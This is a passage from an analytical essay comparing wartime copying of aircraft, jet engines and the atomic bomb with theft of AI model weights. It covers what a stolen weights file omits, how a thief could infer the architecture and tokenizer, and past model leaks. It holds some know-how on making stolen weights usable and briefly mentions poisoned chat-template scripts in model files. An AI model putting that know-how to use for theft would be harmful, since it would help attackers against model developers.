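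German know-how might have prevented the crash. Walter's engineers had been putting rockets into aircraft since 1936, and one of them could have looked at the tank and the flight plan and suggested a gentler climb or more fuel. But experienced teams also make this kind of mistake on first flights. Japanese engineers could have found it themselves by tilting a half-full tank on a test stand, and they worked out the likely cause within weeks. The accident is better evidence that the programme was rushed than that Japan lacked a particular German secret.

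A few days after the crash, a propellant mixture exploded during a ground test. The engineers still hoped to resume flying in late August, but Japan surrendered on 15 August and all work on the Shusui stopped.

### What held the programme back

The Shusui was still far from service when surrender ended the programme. The Me 163B took about a year to get from its first powered flight to service. At the same pace, the Shusui would have reached a squadron in the summer of 1946. Japan might have moved faster, because its factories had already prepared much of the tooling and its pilots were training on gliders, or slower, because of air raids and fuel problems.

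The navy's changing requirements and the pressure on suppliers caused trouble at Mitsubishi, but they explain little of the delay before the first powered flight, because the lack of an engine held up the airframe from January to June.

The loss of the German engine therefore set the Japanese project back significantly. If the one aboard I-29 had reached Japan in the summer of 1944, engineers could have taken it apart, measured it, run it and compared its working pump with their own. This could have saved several months, perhaps most of the gap between January and June. German specialists working alongside them would probably have saved more.

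Yet several months would not have been enough. Even if the Toku-Ro.2 had been ready in January with the airframe, and had worked well, at the German pace the fighter would have entered service around the start of 1946, after the war was over. For the Shusui to matter, Japan would also have had to start at least a year earlier.

The effects of bombing and shortages are harder to isolate. American bombers attacked Mitsubishi's engine works in Nagoya on 13 December 1944, six days after a severe earthquake had damaged factories in the same area. The shortages came partly from the same submarine blockade that had sunk the drawings. Shortages would have hurt the programme more if it had gone well, because a squadron needs much more propellant than a handful of prototypes.

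Lack of time was probably the most important cause. Missing know-how came next, because it delayed the engine when Japan had no time to spare. Propellant production had not yet stopped the programme, but it would likely have been the next obstacle once Japan had a reliable engine. This ranking depends on a guess about how fast Japan could have moved in peacetime, so someone who thinks the engine would have taken years longer could reasonably put know-how first.

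### The Me 163's record in Germany

The Shusui was a copy of an aircraft that Germany got little out of either, even though Germany had Walter, Lippisch's design, the factories and the trained crews.

German factories built about 370 Me 163s. The fighter entered combat in 1944, mainly with the wing JG 400, which defended synthetic-fuel plants near Leipzig. It is usually credited with nine victories, and even generous counts are below twenty. Allied bombers were flying over Germany in formations of hundreds, so that few victories made no difference to the war. Even by the generous counts, JG 400 lost more than half as many aircraft in combat as it shot down, and it lost others in accidents.

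The speed that made the aircraft attractive also caused some of the trouble. An Me 163 attacking a bomber from behind closed the distance at around 150 metres a second, which left the pilot two or three seconds to aim and fire. The Shusui would have had the same problem. Its guns fired faster shells than the German guns did, which makes aiming easier, but fewer of them per second. With 60 rounds for each gun, the pilot could shoot for about eight seconds in total.

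The Me 163 was the fastest fighter in the world, but it ran out of fuel after one or two passes and had to glide home. Allied pilots learned to follow it, and without power its pilot had only one attempt at landing. Accidents killed some German pilots and ground crew even though they had detailed procedures and plenty of practice.

Germany ran short of propellant too. The Me 163 competed for peroxide with the V-2, which used it to drive its pumps, and with the launching catapults of the V-1 flying bomb. By the end of 1944 JG 400 had received about 90 aircraft, but lack of fuel kept most of them on the ground. Germany had this shortage even though it had built the world's leading peroxide industry, so Japan's difficulties should not be blamed mainly on poor copying.

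A better copy would also have faced different American tactics. The Shusui was meant to catch high-flying B-29s, but in March 1945 the Americans began sending large numbers of them over Japanese cities at night and at low altitude. A rocket's fast climb was no advantage there, and a pilot had little chance of finding a target and gliding home in the dark. Daylight raids continued, but from April P-51 fighters based on Iwo Jima could escort the bombers and wait for a Shusui to run out of fuel.

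Officials in Tokyo could not have known most of this when they made the agreement in late 1943. The Me 163 had not yet seen combat, and they were buying it based on its speed, its rate of climb and a visit to a test unit. A thief of model weights is usually better informed, because it can often use the model as a customer before deciding whether to steal the weights.

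## Other copied technologies, with more help and with less

The Shusui is only one project, and Japan's surrender cut it short, so it supports only limited conclusions. Japan was also copying a German jet engine at the time, with even less to work from. The Soviet Union had far more to work from when it copied an American bomber and atomic bomb a few years later.

### A jet engine from one drawing

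The jet engine drawing that Iwaya brought to Japan in July 1944 was a lengthwise cross-section of the BMW 003A, one of Germany's first jets. It had no dimensions, according to Katsumata's *Systematic Survey of Jet Engine Technology for Commercial Aircraft*, a history from Japan's national science museum. The navy's air arsenal at Yokosuka used the drawing to develop the Ne-20 jet engine.

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor at the front. The arsenal already had its own jet engine, the Ne-12, but it was too heavy. It relied partly on a centrifugal compressor, which flings the air outwards. The German engine used only an axial compressor, in which rows of small blades push the air straight back. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog that gives no sources, reports that the engineers saw how similar the two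 designs were and judged the German compressor better.

They could see this because they had been working on the problem for years. Captain Tokiyasu Tanegashima began studying gas turbines for the navy in 1938, on a small budget, and the first Japanese jet engine ran in the summer of 1943. The engine was a disappointment, but its builders knew what a jet engine needed. Japanese companies also had experience with steam turbines. Someone without that background would have learned little from the drawing beyond the engine's long, thin shape.

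The arsenal finished the design at the end of January 1945 and first ran the engine on 26 March, in a cave cut into a cliff. The compressor did not produce enough pressure, so Osamu Nagano, one of the leading engineers, took out the fixed blades, bent them on an anvil and put them back. (In Katsumata's history, engineers twisted blades with pliers.) The turbine blades were a worse problem, because Japan could not spare the nickel for a heat-resistant alloy and the steel it used instead cracked after an hour or two. Thicker blades lasted four or five hours but made the engine less efficient, as Weapons and Warfare describes.

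On 7 August 1945 two Ne-20 jet engines powered the first flight of the Kikka, a small attack aircraft built by Nakajima. The flight lasted 12 minutes, according to the National Museum of Nature and Science's *Japan's first purely domestic jet engine* (2022). A few days later the Kikka ran off the end of the runway on its second take-off. The rockets fitted to help it take off had forced its nose up, the pilot abandoned the take-off, and the brakes were too weak to stop the aircraft. The engines do not seem to have been at fault.

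The Ne-20 was smaller than the BMW engine and gave about 480 to 500 kilograms of thrust, against roughly 800. Aviation of WWII's *Japanese jet engines*, which seems to come from an Allied report written soon after the war, calls it simple and fairly well designed, and suggests that further development could have raised the thrust to about 590 kilograms. Its account of the engine's origins is less reliable. It says the work began when the BMW drawings arrived in May 1944, but Iwaya was still at sea then. Americans later assembled one Ne-20 from two captured engines and ran it for 11 hours 46 minutes, according to Pacific Wrecks' *Ne-20 Turbo Jet Engine*. This suggests the arsenal's limit of four or five hours was cautious, but a squadron would still have needed new engines constantly.

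Japan had less information about the jet than about the Me 163, but its jet engine still worked better in the air than its rocket engine. Earlier experience is probably the main reason. The jet also burned ordinary fuels, including a distillate of pine roots mixed with petrol, so it did not need a new chemical industry.

The navy also gave the drawing to three companies, which allows a rough comparison with the arsenal. Ishikawajima-Shibaura built one engine but had not finished testing it when the war ended. Nakajima had three under construction, and Mitsubishi was still designing its engine. Only the arsenal, which had the most experience with jets, built an engine that flew. But the companies were attempting larger engines, and Nakajima did not start until May 1945, so experience may explain only part of the difference.

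### Three complete bombers

The Soviet Union had a much better sample to copy. It had asked the United States for B-29s and been refused, but in 1944 three American B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it kept the aircraft, and it later sent the crews home.

Joseph Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bombers. Tupolev's team left one untouched for reference, used the second for test flights and took the third apart. According to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, which reports research published by the Smithsonian in 2001, they measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 drawings. Other accounts give 105,000 as the number of drawings, perhaps by confusing the two. About 900 factories and research institutes took part. People worked 12 to 14 hours a day,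 seven days a week, and knew that failure could mean exile to Siberia.

Soviet engineers had a complete B-29 to copy, but they still had a lot to work out. American factories had made its aluminium skin in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled sheet in millimetres, so the nearest Soviet thickness was always slightly too thick or too thin. The engineers had to recheck the strength of each piece, and they kept the extra weight to about one per cent. They also couldn't tell from measuring a part what alloy it contained or how the factory had heated and cooled it, so laboratories had to find that out.

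The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about two years after Stalin's order. Boeing had taken about as long to get from a contract for the first B-29s to a first flight in September 1942, so by that measure a complete sample saved no time. But Boeing had already studied large bombers for years and had suppliers who could make what it needed. Soviet industry had to learn to make pressurised cabins, remote-controlled guns and bombing radar as it went along.

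A fairer comparison is with what Tupolev would have done without the B-29s. His team had designed a similar bomber, the "64", by August 1944, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The government dropped it in June 1945 in favour of an exact copy of the B-29. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* reports that the air force had not expected a heavy bomber of its own until the early 1950s. The copy, the Tu-4, entered service in 1949, so copying probably saved a few years.

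The Soviet Union had also learned from Americans before it copied the B-29. In the 1930s it built American Wright aircraft engines under licence and sent engineers to the Douglas company in California to prepare to build the DC-3 airliner. Boeing did not help Tupolev's team, but many of the people who made the Tu-4 worked in an industry that Americans had helped to train. The bomber's engine was a Soviet design descended from the Wright engines, not a strict copy of the B-29's.

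Still, some of the B-29's faults carried over to the Soviet copy. The B-29's engines were notorious for catching fire, and Vladimir Rigmant, director of the Tupolev museum, told the Smithsonian's panel that the Soviet engines also caught fire at first. Soviet engineers later fixed the overheating.

Soviet factories built about 850 Tu-4s, and one dropped an atomic bomb in a test in 1951. By then the Tu-4 was already dated. It could reach most of the United States only on a one-way trip, and in Korea that year Soviet-built MiG-15 jets were shooting down B-29s, the bomber it was copied from. The project may have had more lasting value for the factories. Boyne argues in *Carbon Copy Bomber* that it modernised the whole Soviet aircraft industry, down to the smallest parts suppliers.

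### Spies and the Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The most important spies, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a nuclear chain reaction starts. Other spies supplied plans of an American plant, a tiny sample of uranium-235 and part of the bomb's trigger.

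The Americans also gave away useful information when they published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked, on 11 August 1945, days after dropping the bombs. The report deliberately left out a lot, but it showed which methods were worth trying and how large the effort had to be.

The stolen design was especially valuable because the Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up most of what they could find, to slow other countries down. The simplest kind of bomb needs uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, and poor ore made that harder. The Soviet Union could use the same ore to make plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needs the more difficult design, which the spies had supplied.

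On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union successfully tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Soviet physicists had done serious work on chain reactions before the war, which is also why they could make good use of what the spies sent.

Michael Gordin, another historian, is more doubtful in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). Soviet scientists could not be sure that the material was free of mistakes or American disinformation, and the project's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. So they checked everything again. Gordin thinks it is an open question whether the spying saved any time, though it did greatly reduce their uncertainty.

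Holloway's view seems more likely, because checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, but his estimate of two or three years is still an informed guess. A lack of plutonium also held up the project. The first Soviet reactor built to make it started only in June 1948, and no document could have replaced that reactor.

### What laser builders could not learn from papers

Both Soviet projects had a dictator's backing and a huge budget. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins studied copying on a much smaller scale, that of the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced this powerful gas laser in 1970. It fires an electric discharge across a tube of carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. It was fairly cheap and simple, and British laboratories soon tried to build their own.

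Collins interviewed the scientists about where they had got their information, and found that:

- Nobody built a working laser from published papers alone.
- Nobody succeeded with help only from a go-between who had not built one.
- Even with a helper who had built one, laboratories usually needed a good deal of contact, such as visits and phone calls, and some still failed.

The scientists were competent and the papers were not obviously wrong. One problem was the wiring between the electrodes and the capacitors, which store the charge. If a wire was too long, the discharge failed. Some people who had built working lasers had kept the wires short without realising that the length mattered, so they did not mention it. A visitor who copied the whole arrangement would get the length right by accident.

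The study covers only a few laboratories, and those with the best contacts may also have been the keenest or the best funded. Some of the missing knowledge was also tacit only temporarily. Once people understood that the length of the wire mattered, they could put that in a paper, and a later builder might need much less contact than the first ones did.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the best-known case for the idea that the world could "uninvent" the bomb. They interviewed current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers said they relied on judgement, for example about whether a computer model had left out something important, and that newcomers took years to acquire it by working with experienced people. MacKenzie and Spinardi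 also argue that if a written design were enough to build a bomb, later countries should have built one much faster than the first, but most took longer than the Manhattan Project. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, but after deciding in January 1947 to build its own, it still needed more than five years.

That history is weaker evidence than it looks, because most countries that followed the United States spent far less than it had and needed time to produce uranium or plutonium. The designers also had some reason to stress how hard they would be to replace, since their jobs were less secure after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992.

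An American experiment in the 1960s supports the opposite view. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. By 1967 they had a design that experts reportedly thought would work. But they never had to build it, and they had some indirect help from experienced designers, who worked out the results of imaginary tests the physicists described. The experiment suggests that a good physicist can get a long way in designing a bomb on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi are more convincing about turning a design into a reliable weapon.

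### Has copying become harder?

Most of these cases are from the 1940s. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying advanced weapons has become much harder since then. Modern weapons have far more parts, which affect one another in ways that are hard to predict, so a small mistake in one part can ruin the whole weapon. The knowledge needed to avoid these mistakes is spread across large teams and is often tacit. A country that wants to copy a modern fighter therefore needs laboratories, suppliers and engineers nearly as good as those of the country that designed it.

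Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up with a rival's weapon. Britain's *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, and Germany had its first equivalent in service about three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli argue that it was still inferior, even though China had access to foreign technology and to data stolen by hackers. Its engines were a particular weakness, and early J-20s used Russian ones.

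Jet engines give their argument some support. In 1945, Nagano could improve a compressor by bending its blades on an anvil. The turbine blades in a modern fighter engine are often single crystals of metal with tiny cooling channels inside, and the gas around them can be hotter than the metal's melting point. China spent more than twenty years developing the WS-10, its first modern engine of this kind, even though it could buy similar Russian engines and take them apart.

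Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in the same journal, *International Security*, later in 2019. They questioned how much one comparison could show about modern weapons in general. The F-22 is among the hardest things a country could try to copy, and a drone or a missile may be much easier. China also does not need an equal of the F-22 to threaten American forces in the western Pacific. Larger numbers of cheaper aircraft, or missiles that hit airfields, might be enough. China was behind in 2019, but it has now built hundreds of J-20s and fitted its own engines to them.

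Gilli and Gilli are probably right that copying the most complex weapons has become slower, but it is less clear whether that is enough to protect the leader.

### What the successful copiers had in common

The table leaves out the J-20, because it is unclear how much the stolen data contributed to it.

| Copy | What the recipient received | What it already had | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
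| J8M (Shusui) | A manual and some papers | A strong aircraft industry, little experience with liquid-fuelled rockets | 1 year from specification to powered flight | Crashed on its only powered flight |
| Ne-20 | One drawing without dimensions | Six years of work on jets | About 1 year from the drawing's arrival to flight | Worked, but wore out within hours |
| Tu-4 | Three complete aircraft | A similar design and a large industry | About 2 years from order to flight | About 850 built, some flaws copied |
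| Soviet atomic bomb | About 10,000 pages and a few samples | Strong physics, poor uranium ore | 4 years from the first American test | Worked at the first test |
| TEA laser | Papers and, for some laboratories, contact with builders | Trained laser scientists | Varied | Success only after contact with builders |

Absorptive capacity has the most consistent support. The arsenal had run a jet engine before it saw the German drawing, Tupolev had designed a bomber like the B-29, and Soviet physicists already understood chain reactions. In all three cases the evidence of ability predates the copying, which avoids the circular reasoning of inferring ability from success.

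Before 2003, Libya bought centrifuges, centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had earlier taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. It received more equipment for a bomb programme than Soviet spies ever sent to Moscow. But Libya had few people who could use the equipment, and in December 2003 it gave up the programme without a working enrichment plant.

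A more complete sample seems to have made copies more faithful, but not necessarily faster to produce. The Soviet Union could reproduce a whole bomber, including systems its engineers had never made, while Japan's engineers produced a smaller, cruder engine in half the time. But the times in the table can't be compared directly, because a single engine is a much smaller job than a four-engined bomber. The times also end at different stages, since a first flight can come years before a useful weapon, while the first Soviet test used a complete bomb.

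Collins found that a go-between who had never built a laser was not enough, yet Iwaya had never built a jet engine, the couriers who collected Fuchs's papers had never built a bomb, and both projects succeeded. This is probably because their governments paid large teams to keep trying until something worked, whereas a British laser laboratory could give up and study something else. If so, contact with people who have built the technology mostly saves time and failed attempts. It would then be very valuable to a copier in a hurry, as Japan was in 1945, and less valuable to a rich state that can wait.

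The choice of cases probably makes copying look easier than it is. Historians and museums take more interest in a jet that flew than in one that was never built, and Libya is the only weak recipient here. Most of the others were large industrial states, at war or preparing for one, that could order thousands of people to work on the problem. The studies of tacit knowledge may make copying look harder than it is, because sociologists who study it tend to pick technologies where it causes problems.

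All these recipients, like Mitsubishi, had to build what they copied. Using a captured machine is much quicker. In the summer of 1945, nearly two years before the first Tu-4 flew, a Soviet pilot named Reidel flew one of the captured B-29s from Vladivostok to Moscow, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Made in the USSR*. He had to learn to fly an unfamiliar aircraft, which is far easier than learning to build one. A thief with stolen model weights is closer to Reidel's position than to Tupolev's. The thief can also copy the file any number of times, while the Soviet Union had only three B-29s until its factories could make more. The times in the table are therefore a poor guide to how soon a thief could use a stolen model, but a better guide to how long it might take to build the next one.

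## What a weights file contains and what it leaves out

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a very large file of numbers. The developer turns those numbers into a working assistant using several small files and a lot of software. The table assumes that the thief took only the weights file.

| Part of a release | What it does | Does the thief have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Yes |
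| Names and shapes | Label each block of numbers and give its size | Usually |
| Configuration | Lists settings, such as the number of layers | Sometimes; can infer most of it and test the rest |
| Architecture code | Sets out the calculations to do with the weights | No; can use public code for a standard design, but must rebuild a new one |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens and gives each a number | Depends on the file format; can often use a public one |
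| Chat format | Marks where each message begins and ends | Depends on the file format; can find it by trial |
| Serving software | Runs the model on many chips for many users | No; can download public programs for a standard design |
| System prompt and tools | Give the assistant standing instructions and let it search the web or run code | No; has to write new ones |

### Numbers, names and code

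A weights file stores the weights in arrays, or tables of numbers, and common file formats include a name and shape for each array. In the smallest version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in 2023, one array is named "layers.0.attention.wq.weight" and measures 4,096 by 4,096. From the name, an engineer can tell that the array belongs to the first layer (programmers count from zero) and to attention, the step in which the model computes which earlier tokens matter for the next one.

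The shapes alone give away a lot. One table in that model has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, so the model must know 32,000 tokens and turn each into a list of 4,096 numbers. A second table of the same size turns the results back into tokens. Between them are 32 layers, each with four arrays like the one above and three that measure 4,096 by 11,008. Leaving out a few tiny arrays, the number of weights is:

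2 × 32,000 × 4,096 + 32 × (4 × 4,096² + 3 × 4,096 × 11,008) ≈ 6.74 billion

Meta calls this the 7-billion version, so a thief who did this sum would know that the list was complete.

Other settings don't affect the shapes of the arrays. LLaMA splits its attention arrays between 32 "heads", which respond to different patterns, but 64 smaller heads would fit in arrays of the same size. The activation function, a simple curve that the model applies to numbers partway through each layer, has no weights. Some newer models send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. A thief could count the experts but could not tell from the shapes how many the model uses for each token.

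These settings are usually in the configuration file or the code. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, warns beginners that saving a model's parameters does not save its architecture, which they have to write in code again before they can load the parameters. A reader of Banerjee's post on stolen weights pointed out that the file format matters too. A bare list of numbers is much harder to interpret than a file that also contains the model's structure.

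The tokenizer could cause more trouble than its small size suggests. The model has a row of numbers for each token, but nothing in the row shows which piece of text it stands for. If the developer has published the tokenizer or borrowed a public one, the thief can download it. Otherwise the thief has something like a code in which each word fragment has its own number. The thief could use the model to help break the code, because it predicts which numbers tend to follow which, and the thief knows what ordinary English looks like. It is unclear how long this would take for a large model.

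Some formats store the smaller parts with the weights. A file in GGUF, a popular format for running models on home computers, can include the chat format as a small script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes attackers who hid malicious instructions in such scripts. A model can often still answer without the right chat format, but it tends to answer worse because its developer trained it on conversations laid out in a particular way.

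The system prompt and tools are the easiest parts to do without. In March 2026, a packaging error at the AI company Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of code from its programming assistant, Claude Code, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The leak revealed the software around the model but not the model itself. Someone who steals the weights has the model but lacks that software, which is easier to replace. A few good programmers could not recreate the weights, but they can write a usable set of tools.

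### Can a thief work out the rest?

A thief can test a guess about the architecture by running the model on ordinary text and checking how well it predicts each next token. Suppose there are five plausible activation functions, four numbers of attention heads and six ways of recording the order of the tokens. Trying every combination would take 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 tests. If each right answer improves the predictions on its own, the thief can settle one setting at a time, which takes at most 5 + 4 + 6 = 15 tests.

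One reply in *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* suggests doing this for the activation function. Attackers without the file have a harder job, since they must work out even the size of each layer, which someone with the file can usually just read. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) describes a way to find a layer's size by guessing one unit, then two, and so on, and running part of the attack for each guess until the results reveal the true size.

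The test works less well when a wrong setting does only a little damage. According to the same forum reply, language models are "weirdly resilient", so a model with the wrong activation function might still run. A thief might then use a slightly worse model for months without noticing. This is the most realistic way to end up with the forum's "inferior bizarro model". But the thief could compare the copy's test scores with those the developer has published, or put the same questions to the developer's public service, whereas Japan had no Me 163 to fly alongside its glider.

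A new kind of architecture would be much harder to work out, because the thief would have no list of likely answers to try. Another person in the thread guessed that rebuilding a model from a list of named arrays would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much of the design was new. They cited Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, which outsiders needed a fair amount of work to run properly even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code.

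The upper end of that range is hard to believe. A million person-years is 100,000 researchers working for ten years, which is probably more work than the whole field has put into language models. The thief would also have a great advantage over the original inventors, because the thief could test a design by checking whether the finished weights work with it. The lower end is more plausible for a model with a few unpublished features.

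Someone who copies a weights file from a company's server would normally get the labels as well as the numbers. An attacker who infers the numbers from a chip's physical behaviour may get them without labels. Computer Architecture Today, a blog on computer hardware research, argues that recovered parameters are no use without the architecture. That is true, but the attacks it covers are the kind that rely on a chip's physical behaviour.

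*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on what happens when the code is missing. It describes an investigator who has to test the image-recognition model in a drone without help from its maker. An existing tool recovered all 9.3 million weights and the order of the 34 layers, but the model still would not run because its maker had added custom code.

The researchers' own tool, Zen, takes a snapshot of the computer's memory while the model is running. In the drone's case it found 59,054 functions (short pieces of program), of which only 342 belonged to the model. It then searched a library of public models and matched the drone's to YOLOv5, a well-known image-recognition model. The maker had added eight functions and nine classes (larger bundles of code) and changed three functions. With those additions, the public version of YOLOv5 could run the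 drone's weights. Zen matched all 21 models in the trial to the right public model, even when the maker had customised up to 83 per cent of the original.

So custom code can stop a thief who has only the weights, though the amount of missing code may be small. But Zen had the running program to work from, while a thief with only the weights would have to write the missing code. The models in the trial also had public relatives. A leading company's model may have no close public relative, although most large language models still share the same basic design.

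A thief would probably not often get the weights without the code. RAND regards the architecture as harder to protect than the weights, because it is much smaller and more people need to know it. An engineer could memorize it. Several people in the forum thread make the same point about the code, and Banerjee expects anyone able to steal weights to have taken many of the company's other secrets too. The servers that run a model need both the weights and the code, so an intruder there would find them close together.

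This is a good argument about a skilled intruder, but it would not cover every theft. A thief might copy a backup disk that holds only weights, or a company might keep its code in a hard-to-read form. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo accepts that a thief can't always work out the full architecture from the weights, but considers this a minor obstacle. That seems right for a mostly conventional model. A capable team might find the missing settings in days or weeks, though an unusual design might take months.

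AI may shorten this work further. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can interpret and change another model's raw weights when given them as text. A smaller model on Willison's laptop could also interpret them. This suggests that a thief could use AI for some of the analysis, although explaining a file of several terabytes would be much harder than interpreting a set of numbers short enough to paste into a prompt.

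Weights can also contain traces the developer did not mean to leave. Training starts with random numbers, which a computer generates from a value called a seed. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) shows how to recover that seed when training has left some weights unchanged. Each unchanged weight gives 24 equations about the 19,968 bits inside the random-number generator. In one case, 833 such weights and 31 relations already known from the generator's design were enough to solve for every bit. However, the seed would not help a thief run the model, and it reveals very little about the data and methods that made the model good.

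### Models that leaked

Several models have leaked since 2022, and outsiders got them working quickly. In August 2022 Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text, appeared on the forum 4chan shortly before its planned release, according to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*. Its makers were about to publish it anyway, so the leak is weak evidence about theft.

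NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools, launched its own version of Stable Diffusion on 3 October 2022. Three days later it suffered a breach, and its source code and models ended up online. Users were able to run the image model in public software within days because Stable Diffusion's architecture and code were already public and NovelAI had kept most of the design.

However, one of NovelAI's changes did not show in the weights. Stable Diffusion passes the user's words through a text encoder, a network of stacked layers, and uses the output of the last layer. In a post on its improvements, NovelAI explains that it used the second-to-last layer instead because the model then mixed up ideas less. When the company trained with the last layer, a request for a character in a red dress tended to give her red hair and eyes too. The text encoder has the same layers either way,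 so nobody could find this choice by counting arrays.

Outsiders had to change the layer setting by hand. *关于 AUTOMATIC1111/stable-diffusion-webui 的 FAQ*, an anonymous Chinese guide to a popular program for running these models, tells readers to set it to 2 for NovelAI's model and insists that no other value is right. NovelAI had also changed its code to raise the limit on request length from 75 tokens to 225, by sending each request through the encoder in three pieces.

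The layer setting was as easy to miss as the length of the wire in Harry Collins's laser study, but NovelAI's programmers, unlike the laser builders, knew about their setting and had to write it down for the program to work. Much of what would be tacit knowledge in a laboratory has to be explicit in software, so a thief who takes the code also gets that knowledge.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It published a paper and the code but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. The weights leaked on 3 March, according to the timeline in *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, a leaked Google memo. Anyone with powerful enough graphics chips could immediately run them with Meta's code.

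Running LLaMA on ordinary computers took another week. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a program that could run LLaMA on a laptop. It stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the smallest version to about 4 gigabytes. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, describes running that version on a laptop the same night and a larger one the next morning. By 13 March other people had LLaMA working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, and on a phone, though the phone took 26 seconds per token. Replicate's *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023) remarks on how much people had already built around the model by 18 March.

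The model known as "miqu" took even less time. On about 28 January 2024, someone posted it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with a note that it used the same chat format as models from the French company Mistral. Within days, users found that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it, as reported in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

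Mistral had built miqu by retraining Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, so public software could already run it. Someone had quantised the leaked copy, rounding its weights to save space, as Gerganov did with LLaMA. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the copy still beat Mistral's best model of the time in some tests.

These leaks were favorable cases for a thief. In every case the public knew all or nearly all of the architecture before the weights leaked, and the models were small enough for amateurs to run. Their owners had not guarded them very closely either. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta gave LLaMA to almost anyone who asked nicely, and that Mistral had been fairly relaxed about miqu. A few days is therefore a reasonable estimate for a stolen model with a familiar design, but could be far too short for one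 with an unpublished design.

According to Fortune's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), outsiders reportedly gained access in April 2026 to Mythos, a model that Anthropic was trying to protect. They reportedly got in through a vendor and were able to use the model, which is different from having a copy of its weights. A company can shut off access once it finds out, but Meta's requests to take down copies of LLaMA did not stop people from sharing them.

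### Which part of the Me 163 is a weights file?

The things that Japan received, or hoped to receive, match different parts of an AI model.

| Aircraft | AI model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The manual and papers that Iwaya carried | A published paper about a model | Papers sometimes come with working code |
| The full drawings lost on RO-501 | Training code and a full account of the data | The recipient may be able to rent the "factory" |
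| A look-alike built by watching the original | A model distilled from another model's answers | Answers give much more detail than a view from outside |
| A finished Me 163 | A full set of weights | The recipient can make exact copies for almost nothing |
| Peroxide, airfields and ground crews | Chips, electricity and skilled staff | The same chips can run many different models |

The Shusui belongs in the first row because Mitsubishi worked from a general description, much as an AI company might read a rival's paper and train a similar model.

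Distillation differs from stealing weights because the copier learns from the original model's outputs. Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to distill its models. An engineer who filmed an Me 163 from the edge of an airfield could estimate its speed and rate of climb, but would learn little about the pumps. Similarly, a copier can train a model to imitate the original's answers without learning how the original produces them. The new model has its own weights, and may fail on questions unlike those the copier asked.

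A weights file is most like a finished aircraft, but it is far easier to copy exactly. Tupolev's team had three complete B-29s and still needed about two years to fly its first copy. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A thief can then run a short calculation on both files to check that they are identical.

An exact copy of the file matters because, as Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, a model's weights and architecture together fully determine how it behaves. Each change Mitsubishi made to the Me 163's design could have caused a problem the Germans never had, but a thief who loads the right weights into the right code gets the same model. Mistakes in the code or on the chips can still spoil the model's answers, but they don't damage the weights, so the thief can correct the mistakes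 and try again.

A weights file is more fragile than a set of drawings in one respect. Japanese designers could calculate the thickness of a spar missing from the drawings, but a thief who lost most of a model's weights would have to train replacements at great expense. A file with a small gap might still be useful, since researchers have removed some layers from language models without ruining them. This fragility makes little difference in practice, because a thief who still has access can usually copy the missing part later, whereas Germany had to find another submarine to replace lost material.

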